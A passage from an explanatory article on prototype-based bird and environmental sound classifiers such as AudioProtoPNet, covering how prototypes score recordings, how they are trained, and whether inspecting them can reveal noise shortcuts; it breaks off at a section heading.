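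The same method works on a spectrogram. In the example clip, the patch with the call might have the embedding (1, 0, 0), a patch along the bottom (0, 1, 0) and a patch near the end (0, 0, 1). If one of the roadside bird's prototypes is (0, 1, 0), that prototype's similarity map will be bright along the bottom and dark over the call, which suggests that it matches the sound of the car. The whole-clip embedding (1, 1, 1) doesn't show where in the spectrogram each sound is.

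A patch can still contain more than one sound. If the recordist says "sparrow" just as the bird calls, the hiss of the "s" can cover the same high frequencies as the call, and the patch becomes (1, 0, 1). The backbone's filters also take in some of the surrounding spectrogram, so the embedding for the call's patch may include traces of the car noise at lower frequencies.

Nothing in ProtoPNet's training discourages a traffic prototype. Its loss adds two terms to the penalty for wrong labels. The cluster cost is the squared distance between an image's patches and the prototypes of its own class, measured for the closest pair in each image and averaged over all images. The separation cost is the same calculation for the prototypes of other classes, with a minus sign. Minimising both pulls each class's prototypes towards patches that recur in its own images and away from patches in other classes'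 images. A traffic prototype keeps both terms low if nearly every clip of the roadside bird contains traffic and few other clips do.

At this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any real patch. A further step, called projection or "pushing", replaces it with one that does. For each prototype p of a class, software goes through the embeddings z of all patches in all training images of that class and picks the closest:

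p ← the z with the smallest ‖z − p‖

Suppose training has moved one of the roadside bird's prototypes to (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). That bird's clips include a patch with a call over light traffic, at (0.9, 0.4, 0), and a patch with traffic alone, at (0, 1, 0). Their squared distances from the prototype are 0.03 and 0.90. If no other patch is closer, the prototype becomes (0.9, 0.4, 0), and anyone can play that moment of the original recording.

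Projection changes the model, since new clips are compared with slightly different numbers. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the score for the correct class can fall by only a limited amount if the prototypes move only a short way. After projection, they retrain the last layer to suit the new prototypes. Projection removes the need for a decoder. APNet takes its basic design from an earlier image model whose decoder, according to Chen and colleagues, failed to produce realistic pictures from natural photographs.

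After projection, the patch a person plays has the same embedding as the prototype the model uses, which is not true of the recordings that Ren and colleagues displayed. But a person hears the sound, not the embedding. Someone who plays the patch (0.9, 0.4, 0) would probably describe it as a bird call with a bit of noise, and couldn't tell by ear that traffic makes up a good part of what the model is matching. Restricting patches to the right class doesn't help much either, because a bird label usually covers a whole file, including any patches of the recordist's voice.

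### Local prototypes for overlapping sounds

Whole-clip prototypes have another problem when a clip needs several labels. A clip with a siren and a dog would have to be close to both a siren prototype and a dog prototype. Two prototypes close to the same clip are also fairly close to each other, which makes sirens and dogs hard to tell apart. Zinemanas and colleagues found it difficult in practice to train APNet for such clips, and developed a follow-up model with local prototypes, each covering a patch of 32 time steps by 32 frequency bands.

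For each local prototype, the follow-up model produces an attention map of where in the clip the prototype occurs and how strongly. The model is trained to rebuild the clip's embedding by placing the prototypes according to their maps and adding them together. The classifier uses only the maps, averaged over time.

Because the model adds prototypes together, it can in principle separate sounds within one patch. It could rebuild the patch (1, 0, 1) from a call prototype and a voice prototype in the same place, whereas ProtoPNet compares the mixture with one prototype at a time. However, the learned prototypes may not correspond to separate sounds, since training only requires that they rebuild the clip.

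These prototypes don't belong to particular classes, so a shortcut would appear as a large weight between, for example, the map of a car prototype and the label for a bird. A prototype that sounds like a car isn't a problem by itself, because the model has to account for every sound in the clip.

Zinemanas and colleagues tested the model on ten-second synthetic mixtures of city sounds. Averaged over ten training runs, its F1 was 58.8%, compared with 57.3% and 58.2% for two conventional networks, but its error rate was slightly worse (0.572, compared with 0.568 and 0.558). The model was much smaller, with 0.15 million parameters, compared with 0.5 million and 9.5 million. The researchers say it still needs testing on natural recordings. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, has planned to use local prototypes on animal recordings that have one label per file and also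 contain human speech and other species.

### Recent audio models

Several later models apply ProtoPNet's idea to sound. AudioProtoPNet, by Heinrich and colleagues, adapts it to clips in which several bird species may call. *This sounds like that* presents SonicProtoPNet, which classifies music genres, instruments and environmental sounds, and can turn its part-prototypes back into audio. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) uses part-prototypes to identify which system generated a fake speech clip. It keeps the projection step and briefly retrains the last layer after each projection.

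Prototypes also have uses that have little to do with explanation. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025) uses them to measure how much useful information pretrained audio models contain. Storing the prototypes in binary form cuts their memory use by a factor of 32. They are not tied to classes, so anyone looking for a shortcut in such a model would again have to follow the weights from each prototype to the labels.

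*APEX* (Kawa, Howil and colleagues, 2026) extracts prototypes from an ordinary classifier after training. It recombines the numbers in the embedding so that each new number responds, as far as possible, to one kind of sound. It then reverses the recombination in the last layer, so the classifier's scores stay exactly the same. The prototypes for each new number are the training clips that produce the highest totals. One version averages over time to find constant sounds such as an engine hum, so it might work well for finding traffic.

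Kawa and colleagues show prototypes for a Golden-crowned Kinglet before and after this recombination. The earlier prototypes look like random noise, and the later ones match features of the sound in the clip. The classifier gives identical scores in both cases, so it can't have relied on noise before and on the call afterwards. Someone who saw only the earlier prototypes could easily have concluded that the classifier relied on noise.

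## How a bird-sound model scores a recording with prototypes

APEX doesn't change a classifier's scores. AudioProtoPNet, which Heinrich and colleagues published in *Ecological Informatics* in 2025, also starts from an ordinary trained classifier but replaces its last layer. It then scores a recording by comparing it with prototypes, so anyone can calculate how much each prototype contributed.

### From patches to a score

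The backbone is a ConvNeXt, a network designed for photographs. It turns the spectrogram of a five-second clip into a grid of patches, each with an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A standard ConvNeXt shrinks an image 32-fold in each direction, so a 256-by-625 spectrogram should give about 8 rows and 19 columns. Each patch covers about a quarter of a second and an eighth of the frequency bands, though its embedding also reflects some of the surrounding sound.

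In the main version of the model, each species has five prototypes, and each prototype is also a list of 1,024 numbers. The model compares a prototype p with a patch embedding e by their cosine similarity:

cos(p, e) = (p · e) / (‖p‖ ‖e‖)

p · e is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in p and e. ‖p‖ is the length of p, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and ‖e‖ is the length of e. Dividing p · e by ‖p‖‖e‖ gives 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposites.

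The embeddings used earlier have three numbers, one each for call, car and voice. A prototype of (4, 3, 0) and a patch of (2, 0, 0) have a dot product of 8 and lengths of 5 and 2, so their cosine similarity is 8/10, or 0.8. A patch of (1, 0, 0) also gives 0.8 because cosine similarity ignores length, whereas ProtoPNet's squared distance would be different for the two patches. This prototype would probably sound like a call with some traffic behind it, but it still has a similarity of 0.6 to a patch of traffic alone, (0, 1, 0).

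For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest similarity anywhere in the grid:

s(j) = the largest value of cos(p(j), e(i)) over all positions i

Here p(j) is the species' jth prototype and e(i) is the embedding of the patch at position i. A call therefore counts the same wherever it occurs in the clip. A half-second call or burst of noise also isn't diluted by the rest of the clip, as it would be in a conventional classifier that averages the patches.

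The last layer combines the similarities into a total for the species, called a logit, and the sigmoid function σ described earlier converts it to a score:

z = b + w(1)s(1) + w(2)s(2) + … + w(5)s(5)

score = σ(z)

The weight w(j) sets how much prototype j counts, and the bias b is a constant for each species. Heinrich and colleagues start every weight at 1 and every bias at −2, and training adjusts them. With these starting values, a species with no similarity to any of its prototypes has a logit of −2 and a score of 0.12. If all five prototypes match perfectly, the logit is 3 and the score is 0.95. Their earlier version had no bias and fixed every weight at 1, so a species with no match at all would have scored 0.5.

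Two restrictions make the model easier to check. Weights can't be negative, so a matching prototype can only raise a species' score. Each prototype also affects only its own species, so a person who suspects a shortcut for one species has only five prototypes to examine. In APNet, a dog-bark prototype could contribute to the score for "children playing".

### A worked example

Suppose a species has just three prototypes. One matches its song, one matches its call, and the third is a noise prototype, meaning that its closest training examples show background sound and not the bird. A clip gives these invented values:

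| Prototype | Highest similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 0.80 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Call | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Noise | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The contributions add up to 3.5. With a bias of −2, the logit is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. Setting the noise prototype's weight to zero removes 0.9, which lowers the logit to 0.6 and the score to 0.65. If an ecologist counts every score above 0.7 as a detection, the species is no longer detected in this recording, though it still would be with a threshold of 0.5.

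The same 0.9 changes the score less when the other evidence is strong. If the similarities to the song and call were 1.00 and 0.80, the score would be 0.95 with the noise prototype and 0.89 without it. Contributions to the logit are therefore better for comparing prototypes than changes in the score.

This calculation is exact, but it covers only the steps after the backbone produces its embeddings. Background noise might also have affected the 0.80 for the song, so deleting the noise prototype is not the same as removing the noise from the recording.

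A score of 0.82 doesn't mean the bird has an 82% chance of being present. Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, compared the scores from a version of the model with 20 prototypes per species against how often the birds were actually present. The scores were too high by an average of 11.7 percentage points on recordings from Colombia and Costa Rica, and too low by 1.2 points on recordings from Hawaii.

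Schwinger and colleagues largely corrected this by replacing σ(z) with σ(z/T + a), where T rescales the logits and a shifts them. They fitted both numbers for each species on the first ten minutes of labelled audio from each test set. The average error fell to about 0.5 points for Colombia and Costa Rica and 0.7 points for Hawaii. The correction makes the scores more realistic but doesn't change each prototype's share of the evidence, so it would not remove a shortcut.

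### Training in two phases

In the first phase, Heinrich and colleagues took the ConvNeXt, which had already been trained on ordinary photographs, and trained it as a conventional classifier on bird recordings for ten passes through the data. In the second phase, they removed its last layer, froze the backbone's weights, and trained the prototypes, the new weights and the biases for another ten passes.

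Because the backbone is frozen, the prototypes can only match patterns that the conventional classifier had already learned to represent. Heinrich and colleagues point out that the prototypes are therefore also useful for studying that classifier. But it had a different last layer, which might have given the same patterns more or less weight.

The first phase minimises only the asymmetric loss, a penalty for wrong scores. A typical training clip has one label, so more than 9,700 species are marked absent, and most of them soon have low scores. An ordinary penalty would add up thousands of these small errors. The usual form of the asymmetric loss shrinks them. For a species with score q, the penalty is

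−(1 − q)^γ₊ log q if the clip has the species' label

−r^γ₋ log(1 − r) if it doesn't, where r = max(q − m, 0)

The exponents γ₊ and γ₋ control how strongly the loss discounts small errors, and γ₋ is usually larger. Absent species with scores below the margin m incur no penalty. With γ₋ = 2 and m = 0, the discount reduces the penalty for an absent species from 0.13 to 0.002 when its score is 0.12, but only from 2.3 to 1.9 when its score is 0.9.

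The second phase adds an orthogonality loss, which discourages a species' prototypes from resembling one another:

L_ortho = (1/(C J²)) Σ ‖P Pᵀ − I‖²

C is the number of species, J is the number of prototypes per species, and the sum covers all species. P has one row for each of a species' prototypes, scaled to length 1, and Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying P by Pᵀ gives the cosine similarity between every pair of that species' prototypes. Subtracting I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, cancels each prototype's similarity to itself. The squared double bars mean squaring all the remaining entries and adding them up.

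For one species with two prototypes whose similarity is 0.6, both remaining entries are 0.6. Their squares add up to 0.72, and dividing by J² = 4 gives a loss of 0.18. The loss would be 0 if the two prototypes were unrelated.

The full loss for the second phase is

L = L_asym + λ L_ortho

where L_asym is the asymmetric loss. Heinrich and colleagues set λ to 1, which weights the two parts equally.

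Neither part requires a prototype to represent a bird. If the training clips for a species contain only two kinds of call, the orthogonality loss pushes the other three prototypes away from those calls, so they can end up matching background noise. This may be one way noise prototypes arise, though the paper doesn't test it. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that species with larger repertoires should have more prototypes. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* dropped the orthogonality loss in a later model because the labels alone kept the prototypes varied enough.

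The earlier version of AudioProtoPNet also had cluster and separation losses, and it replaced each prototype with the closest real patch, as ProtoPNet does. The published model omits these losses and the replacement step. Its prototypes don't have to match any real patch exactly, so the recordings that people look at only approximate them.

### The training data and the added noise

The training recordings come from xeno-canto and cover 9,734 species and more than 6,800 hours. Heinrich and colleagues used at most 500 recordings per species, and detection software picked out a part of each recording that seemed to contain a bird. (The paper gives a total of 1,528,068 clips and also says that each recording supplied exactly one. Both can't be right, because xeno-canto held only about 870,000 recordings in mid-2024.)

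They altered the clips at random during training, partly to help the model distinguish birds from noise:

| Change | Share of clips |
|---|---|
| Mix in background sound recorded without birds | 50% |
| Add artificial noise | 20% |
| Change the volume | 20% |
| Mix up to three clips and keep all their labels | 80% |
| Replace the clip with one that has no birds and no labels | 7.5% |
| Blank out a range of frequencies | 50% |
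| Blank out a stretch of time | 30% |

They also shifted every clip in time within an eight-second window around the detected sound.

Adding noise at random weakens a spurious feature but doesn't remove it. In the invented roadside collection, traffic is audible in 90% of the roadside bird's clips and 5% of the others. Adding traffic noise to a random half of all the clips would raise those figures to 95% and 52.5%, so traffic would be 1.8 times as common with the bird as without it, down from 18 times. Real background recordings contain many other sounds, so adding them would have a smaller effect.

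Mixing clips helps only to a limited extent. If software combines a roadside clip with a robin clip, the result has both birds' labels, so traffic from the roadside clips never appears without the roadside bird's label. The clips without birds address the problem more directly, because the loss penalises any score that background sound produces by itself. However, they can only teach the model to ignore the kinds of background they contain. The paper doesn't compare models trained with and without these changes, so it is unclear how many shortcuts they prevented.

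### Accuracy, and where bird classifiers stand in 2026

Heinrich and colleagues tested the model on seven collections in BirdSet, a benchmark in which experts have labelled the birds in recordings from places such as Peru, Hawaii and the Sierra Nevada. They compared it mainly with the conventional ConvNeXt from the first phase of training and with Perch, a widely used bird classifier from Google.

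They report AUROC (the ROC AUC described earlier) and cmAP, which penalizes false alarms more heavily. To compute cmAP, software sorts the clips from highest to lowest score for one species. At each clip that contains the species, it calculates the share of clips so far that contain it. If only the first and third clips contain the bird, the shares are 1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. cmAP is the mean of these averages over all species.

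AudioProtoPNet had an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for both ConvNeXt and Perch. Its cmAP was 0.42, compared with 0.38 for ConvNeXt and 0.36 for Perch. Its largest gain in cmAP over ConvNeXt was in Peru, where many species call at once (0.30 against 0.21), and its largest over Perch was at Sapsucker Woods in the northeastern United States (0.42 against 0.28). Perch had a slightly higher cmAP in Colombia and Costa Rica (0.39 against 0.38), and the species it scored highest was correct more often there and in Hawaii.

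The prototypes add about 40 million parameters to a network of 97.5 million, but size doesn't explain the improvement over ConvNeXt. A version with one prototype per species is almost exactly the same size as ConvNeXt, and it still scored 0.88 for AUROC and 0.40 for cmAP. Ten or twenty prototypes per species did no better on average than five. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that the model does better because it compares patches separately instead of averaging them. The model also trained for ten extra passes, and the paper doesn't include a conventional classifier with the same amount of training.

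These scores are some evidence that the model doesn't rely on shortcuts found only in xeno-canto recordings. The test recordings come from unattended recorders, so a model that depended on people announcing the species would do badly. But an average over many species can hide a few for which the model relies on the wrong sound.

Newer models have overtaken AudioProtoPNet by a small margin. Van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Perch 2.0*, trained a successor to Perch on more than 1.5 million recordings of birds, other animals and general sounds. Chasmai, Dumoulin and Hamer (2026), in *METAPERCH*, built a related model that also learns from information such as the place and time of each recording. The table adds both models' BirdSet results to those of Heinrich and colleagues. It also includes Bird-MAE, a network that first learns by filling in hidden parts of bird spectrograms.

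| Model | AUROC | cmAP |
|---|---|---|
| Perch (first version) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| AudioProtoPNet, five prototypes per species | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Bird-MAE, large version | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Perch 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| MetaPerch | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Bird-MAE had an advantage because its developers trained it further for each test region. The ranking also depends on the details of the test. When Schwinger and colleagues weighted species by how often they occurred, the 20-prototype AudioProtoPNet had a cmAP of 0.41 and Perch 2.0 had 0.39.

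Perch 2.0 and MetaPerch both contain prototype classifiers modelled on AudioProtoPNet, and their BirdSet scores come from those classifiers. Perch 2.0 has four prototypes per species and uses only the best match. In the worked example, a rule like this would ignore the noise prototype if the weights were equal, because the song matches better. But in a clip without song, the noise prototype alone could determine the score. Van Merriënboer and colleagues use the prototypes to improve the network's training, not to explain its decisions.

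Chasmai and colleagues also compare prototypes with a conventional last layer, on a collection with 1,192 bird species from around the world. MetaPerch's prototype classifier had an AUROC of 0.946, while a conventional classifier using the same backbone had 0.811. For Perch 2.0, the figures were 0.924 and 0.739. Here too, the conventional classifier averages the patches, so the advantage may come from keeping the patches separate rather than from the prototypes.

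These newer models are also more likely to represent background sound because of how they are trained. Perch 2.0 learns to identify which recording a five-second window came from. Two windows from one recording may not contain the same call, so a hum or the sound of a stream could be the best clue. MetaPerch learns to predict a recording's location, which Chasmai and colleagues expect will make it use ambient sound. They say this should help with new recordings, but warn that some of the extra information could encourage spurious correlations.

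*Can Tokens Compete?* (2026) describes an entry in the 2026 BirdCLEF+ competition that combined a classifier built on Perch 2.0 with a second network and scored 0.929 on the public leaderboard. Adding prototypes for animals other than birds raised the score to 0.931. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) uses AudioProtoPNet to study training on deliberately altered inputs.

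### How people see and hear a prototype

People can't interpret a list of 1,024 numbers, so Heinrich and colleagues illustrate each prototype with real recordings. They calculate the prototype's highest similarity to each clip in a set of training data and pick the five clips with the highest values. Unlike ProtoPNet's projection step, this search can return clips labelled as other species. Using five clips makes it easier to tell what a prototype matches, because any one clip may contain several sounds.

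For each of the five clips, the software overlays a similarity heatmap on the spectrogram, as ProtoPNet does with photographs. It then draws the smallest box that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity.

The box can mislead in two ways. Every map has a top 5%, so a box appears even when nothing in the clip matches the prototype well. The similarity value next to the clip shows how close the match is. The top pixels may also be scattered. If a bird calls at the start and end of a clip, a box around both calls also contains everything between them. The heatmap shows which parts of the box match.

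Heinrich and colleagues suggest converting a boxed region to sound, with a method such as the Griffin-Lim algorithm, so that people can listen to it. A spectrogram records the energy of each frequency but not its phase, which is where the wave is in its cycle. The algorithm first guesses the phases and makes a waveform. It then calculates that waveform's energies and phases, keeps the phases, puts back the original energies and repeats the process until the result is consistent.

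The conversion loses some detail, partly because the model's spectrograms reduce 1,025 frequency measurements to 256 bands. The original clip sounds better, but it also includes everything outside the box.

Checking the whole model this way would take about 338 hours of listening. The model has five prototypes for each of 9,734 species, or 48,670 in total, and a reviewer would listen once to five clips for each prototype.

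### What inspection found in two species

Heinrich and colleagues discuss two species in detail, the Mountain Chickadee and the Yellow-rumped Warbler, because their prototypes show both the strengths and the problems found in other species' prototypes. They compared the clips closest to the prototypes with a field guide to bird sounds.

| Species | Prototype | What the closest clips show |
|---|---|---|
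| Mountain Chickadee | 1 | A mixture of the chick-a-dee call, gurgle song and whistled song |
| Mountain Chickadee | 2 | Whistled song |
| Mountain Chickadee | 3 | First part of the chick-a-dee call |
| Mountain Chickadee | 4 | Second part of the chick-a-dee call |
| Mountain Chickadee | 5 | Gurgle song |
| Yellow-rumped Warbler | 1 | The most common call |
| Yellow-rumped Warbler | 3 | Mainly background noise |
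| Yellow-rumped Warbler | 4 | Song |
| Yellow-rumped Warbler | 5 | Song |

Most of these prototypes correspond to a recognisable sound. The chickadee's prototype 3, for example, matches the same part of the call in clips with different volumes and backgrounds. The warbler's call occurs three times in one clip, and the map for prototype 1 is bright at all three places.

The model can also separate two birds in one recording. In a test clip with an American Robin and a Black-headed Grosbeak, the robin prototype matched the robin's song and not the grosbeak's call, while the grosbeak prototype matched the call. These matches show that the similarities came from the right parts of the recording, which correct labels alone would not show.

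However, the prototypes cover only some of each species' sounds. None represents the chickadee's alarm or contact calls, or the warbler's flight or alarm calls. Heinrich and colleagues think the training recordings may contain too few examples of these calls, and they expect the model to miss birds that make them. Average accuracy might not reveal the problem if the calls are also rare in the test recordings.

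The warbler's prototypes 4 and 5 both represent its song. The orthogonality loss is supposed to prevent duplicates, but it compares lists of numbers, and two quite different lists can evidently represent what a person would call the same sound. By contrast, the clips closest to the chickadee's prototype 1 contain three kinds of vocalisation, so a person can't tell from a high similarity which one the model detected.

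Some of the clips closest to a prototype came from recordings labelled as other species. Among the five closest to the Yellow-rumped Warbler's prototype 1, one came from a recording labelled as a Wilson's Warbler and another from one labelled as a Brown Creeper. Wilson's Warbler has a very similar call, so the model may be confusing the two species. The Brown Creeper's call isn't similar, which suggests a labelling error, such as an unlisted Yellow-rumped Warbler calling nearby. Heinrich and colleagues say that an ornithologist would need to check. They found a clearer case of an unlisted bird among the clips closest to the grosbeak prototype, where a grosbeak calls in the background of a recording labelled as a Warbling Vireo.

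The warbler's prototype 3 is the noise prototype mentioned at the beginning. Heinrich and colleagues don't identify the source of the noise, which could be wind, distant traffic or hiss from the recorder. The orthogonality loss might have pushed this prototype away from the warbler's calls, or the noise might be more common in the warbler's recordings than in other species'. Comparing how often the noise occurs with each species would help distinguish these explanations.

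The search for closest clips also covered only species found in the Sierra Nevada test recordings. This probably matters little for a song prototype, because the search included all of the warbler's own recordings. It could matter more for noise, which might occur in a recording of any of the 9,734 species. A search of all the training data might find closer matches that make the source of the noise, such as a passing car, obvious.

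Heinrich and colleagues report that some prototypes represent only background noise, but they don't count how many of the 48,670 do. They give the weight of each prototype they show, so readers can calculate its contribution to the logit for those clips, though that contribution may not show how much the model relies on noise. They also note that the model gives people no way to remove a prototype or choose a better one.

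In an appendix, the AudioProtoPNet paper names traffic noise and human speech as sounds that a model might wrongly use to identify birds, and says that looking at or listening to the prototypes could reveal this. The paper doesn't report finding a traffic or speech prototype, or any experiment showing that AudioProtoPNet relied on either sound.

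## From a noise prototype to the claim that the model relies on noise

Suppose an ornithologist looks up the Yellow-rumped Warbler's third prototype, sees mostly noise in the five closest clips, and concludes that the model identifies the warbler partly by background noise. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Sounds affect a species' score only through its prototypes.
2. The displayed clips and boxes show what a prototype responds to.
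3. A person can recognise the sound they show.
4. The prototype affects the model's decisions.
5. It does so because the noise occurs more often with the species than without it.

### The only route to the score

In AudioProtoPNet, a species' logit consists only of a bias and the weighted similarities to its own five prototypes, so sounds can affect the score only through those prototypes. ProtoPNet, by contrast, gives each prototype a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*). A traffic prototype for the roadside bird would therefore also lower the robin's score, and someone who checked only the robin's prototypes would miss this.

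Even in AudioProtoPNet, noise can affect the logit through prototypes other than the noise prototype. The prototype (4, 3, 0) from earlier combines a call with some traffic. Its similarity to a patch with only the call is 0.80. If a car passes during the call and the patch becomes (1, 1, 0), the similarity rises to 0.99. With a weight of 2.5, the car adds almost 0.5 to the logit, even though most listeners would describe the prototype as a call.

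### What the clips and boxes show

Chen and colleagues reason that a prototype should correspond to the part of a picture with the highest similarity to it. Software finds that part by enlarging the small similarity map to cover the whole picture. This assumes that each embedding describes the area directly beneath it.

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) dispute the assumption in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*. They looked at each backbone's receptive field, the part of the picture that can affect a single embedding. For most backbones in earlier work, the average receptive field was the entire picture, and the smallest was about 70% of it. The box, however, encloses only the top 5% of the heatmap. They add that smoothly stretching a coarse grid makes it look like a measurement of every pixel. *This actually looks like that* (2024) makes the same objection to the boxes in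 work on medical scans.

AudioProtoPNet's backbone, a ConvNeXt, also has a very large receptive field. Its third stage applies 27 filters in a row. Each filter extends the field by three cells in every direction, and each cell covers 16 pixels of the spectrogram. Together they reach 27 × 3 × 16 = 1,296 pixels each way, while a clip is about 625 pixels wide. A box around half a second of noise may therefore mark an embedding that also contains traces of a call from four seconds later.

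Even if a distant sound can affect an embedding, the effect may be very small. Sacha and colleagues measured the equivalent effect in four prototype models trained on photographs of birds. They took the prototype that best matched each photograph and drew its box, which in their version surrounds the top 10% of pixels. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps calculated to weaken the match. If the box had contained everything that mattered, the similarity would have stayed the same. In one example it fell by 75%, and in another the strongest match moved to a different part of the picture.

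ProtoPNet did worst on most of Sacha and colleagues' measures, and a model called TesNet did best. TesNet did just as well when they trained it without its special loss terms, so they suspect its measure of similarity is the reason. TesNet projects each patch onto the prototype, whereas ProtoPNet uses the distance between them. AudioProtoPNet's cosine similarity is closer to TesNet's measure, so its boxes may be more reliable than ProtoPNet's, but Heinrich and colleagues don't report a test of this kind.

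There are ways to make the boxes more accurate. Carmichael and colleagues limit the receptive field, draw exactly the region that each embedding depends on, and report competitive accuracy. Sacha and colleagues run each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the matching region masked, and penalise any change in the similarity map. This makes training take about 40% longer. They got the best results by also covering random rectangles of the training images. AudioProtoPNet's training similarly blanks out random stretches of time and frequency, which may help a little.

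A reviewer can also check an individual box. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) deletes the most important pixels, up to 2% of the image, and measures how much the similarity falls where the prototype matched. For sound, a reviewer could silence the boxed region. If the similarity hardly changed, the box would be in the wrong place.

#### Crafted noise and JPEG compression

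A box in the right place can still mislead, because two patches may have similar embeddings without looking or sounding alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated this with three ProtoPNets, each with a different backbone, trained on photographs of 200 bird species. They chose correctly classified photographs in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype matching the bird's head. They then added faint noise, calculated to lower the similarity there and raise it somewhere else, without changing any pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach more closely than it had matched the head. People can't see the difference between the original and altered photographs, and the network still gave the right label.

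Only someone with full access to the network could calculate this noise, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks in general are known to be vulnerable to crafted noise. Wind or traffic is very unlikely to have the same effect by chance, so this experiment doesn't justify dismissing every noise prototype.

Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment is more worrying because it needs no attacker. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed their training photographs as JPEGs at 20% quality. Compression leaves marks that people hardly notice, and these marks now predicted the species. After training, they tested the networks on photographs of the same 100 species, with and without compression. Without compression, the similarity to the best-matching prototype was significantly lower, and so was accuracy. The networks had evidently learned to rely on the compression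 marks. But the displayed prototypes showed parts of birds, so a reviewer would have had no reason to suspect compression.

Bird recordings could contain a similar cue if, for example, most recordings of one species came from phones that compress sound heavily. Hoffmann and colleagues found that altering the training pictures, including with crafted noise, makes ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. They describe their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

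#### Birds classified with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, altered the prototypes instead of the pictures. They used ProtoViT, a prototype model that, unlike ProtoPNet, is built on a transformer, and trained it on the same 200 bird species. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT replaces each prototype with the closest real patch. They searched for the closest patches in photographs of cars, replaced the bird prototypes with the embeddings of those patches, and trained the model for another ten rounds. They also tried photographs of 13 bird species that were not among the 200. The table gives accuracy on new photographs, averaged over five runs.

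| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

Two of the three models lost less than three percentage points with car prototypes. One prototype matched black wings with black car doors, and another matched a bird's eye with a headlight.

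A car patch can help to distinguish birds as long as some species are consistently closer to it than others, because the last layer can turn those differences into correct labels. These prototypes therefore don't establish that the model recognises cars. Similarly, the clips closest to a warbler prototype might contain noise even if the prototype's similarity to ordinary clips varies mainly with the birds in them.

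One reply is that nobody would normally take bird prototypes from photographs of cars. Baniecki and Biecek also note that their method doesn't work on PIP-Net, a prototype model that never replaces its prototypes with real patches. AudioProtoPNet doesn't replace them either. But the clips people see for each prototype still depend on which recordings the software searches. If it searched only recordings from a car park, the closest clips to every prototype would contain cars. Their similarity values would probably be low, so reviewers should check these values as well as the clips.

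For the warbler's third prototype, I still expect noise to be the main cause of the match, since noise is what the closest clips have in common. The image experiments give reasons to check this, but they don't make it unlikely.

### Recognising the sound

A person also has to identify the sound in the box. This is hard when two sounds overlap in one patch, as with the call over light traffic described earlier. It may be impossible when the cue is the microphone. Every microphone slightly strengthens some frequencies and weakens others throughout a recording. If one recordist made most of the recordings of a species, this pattern could predict the label. A listener would hear a slightly dull or bright warbler, and no part of the spectrogram would stand out.

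Hoffmann and colleagues think people can easily spot a flawed explanation in a photograph of a bird, but not in something like a medical scan. Spectrograms are probably closer to medical scans, at least for people who don't work with spectrograms.

#### Studies with people

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people can use explanations of image classifiers. Its 19 studies each had 50 participants, recruited online. Most participants knew little about machine learning. In the ProtoPNet studies, participants saw a photograph of a bird and the prototypes that matched it, without species names, and rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph.

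In one task, participants saw a single prediction and decided whether it was right. They accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the correct one 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The prototypes therefore gave participants some useful information, but participants also found many wrong answers convincing.

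Kim, Meister and colleagues also compared participants' similarity ratings with ProtoPNet's, using a rank correlation in which a negative value would mean agreement. The correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that people and the model judge similarity differently. But the reported p-values (0.49 and 0.12) imply that each correlation comes from about ten data points, which is too few to show whether people and the model agree.

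*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) defends prototypes against this study. It argues that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also objects that participants saw each species' prototypes separately and didn't see the similarity values, although ProtoPNet compares a photograph with all the prototypes and uses those values. Kim, Meister and colleagues had hidden most technical details because their pilot studies suggested that participants needed something simpler. They agree that a better test would involve experts doing real work.

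The task was also quite different from looking for noise. Participants had to judge whether two birds' wings or heads matched, whereas an ornithologist only has to notice that five clips contain traffic and no bird, which is surely easier. The result that applies best here is people's tendency to accept an explanation once they have seen it. Someone who already suspects a traffic shortcut may hear traffic in any low rumble. One precaution would be to mix the clips with others from different prototypes and ask reviewers to name the sounds without telling them the species.

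Playing the clips probably helps more than only looking at their spectrograms. In a user study with recordings of spoken digits, people interpreted explanations better when they heard them than when they saw them. The study is indirect evidence, because its explanations were heatmaps converted to sound, its networks had no prototypes, and spoken digits are much more familiar than hiss or wind.

#### False alarms among 48,670 prototypes

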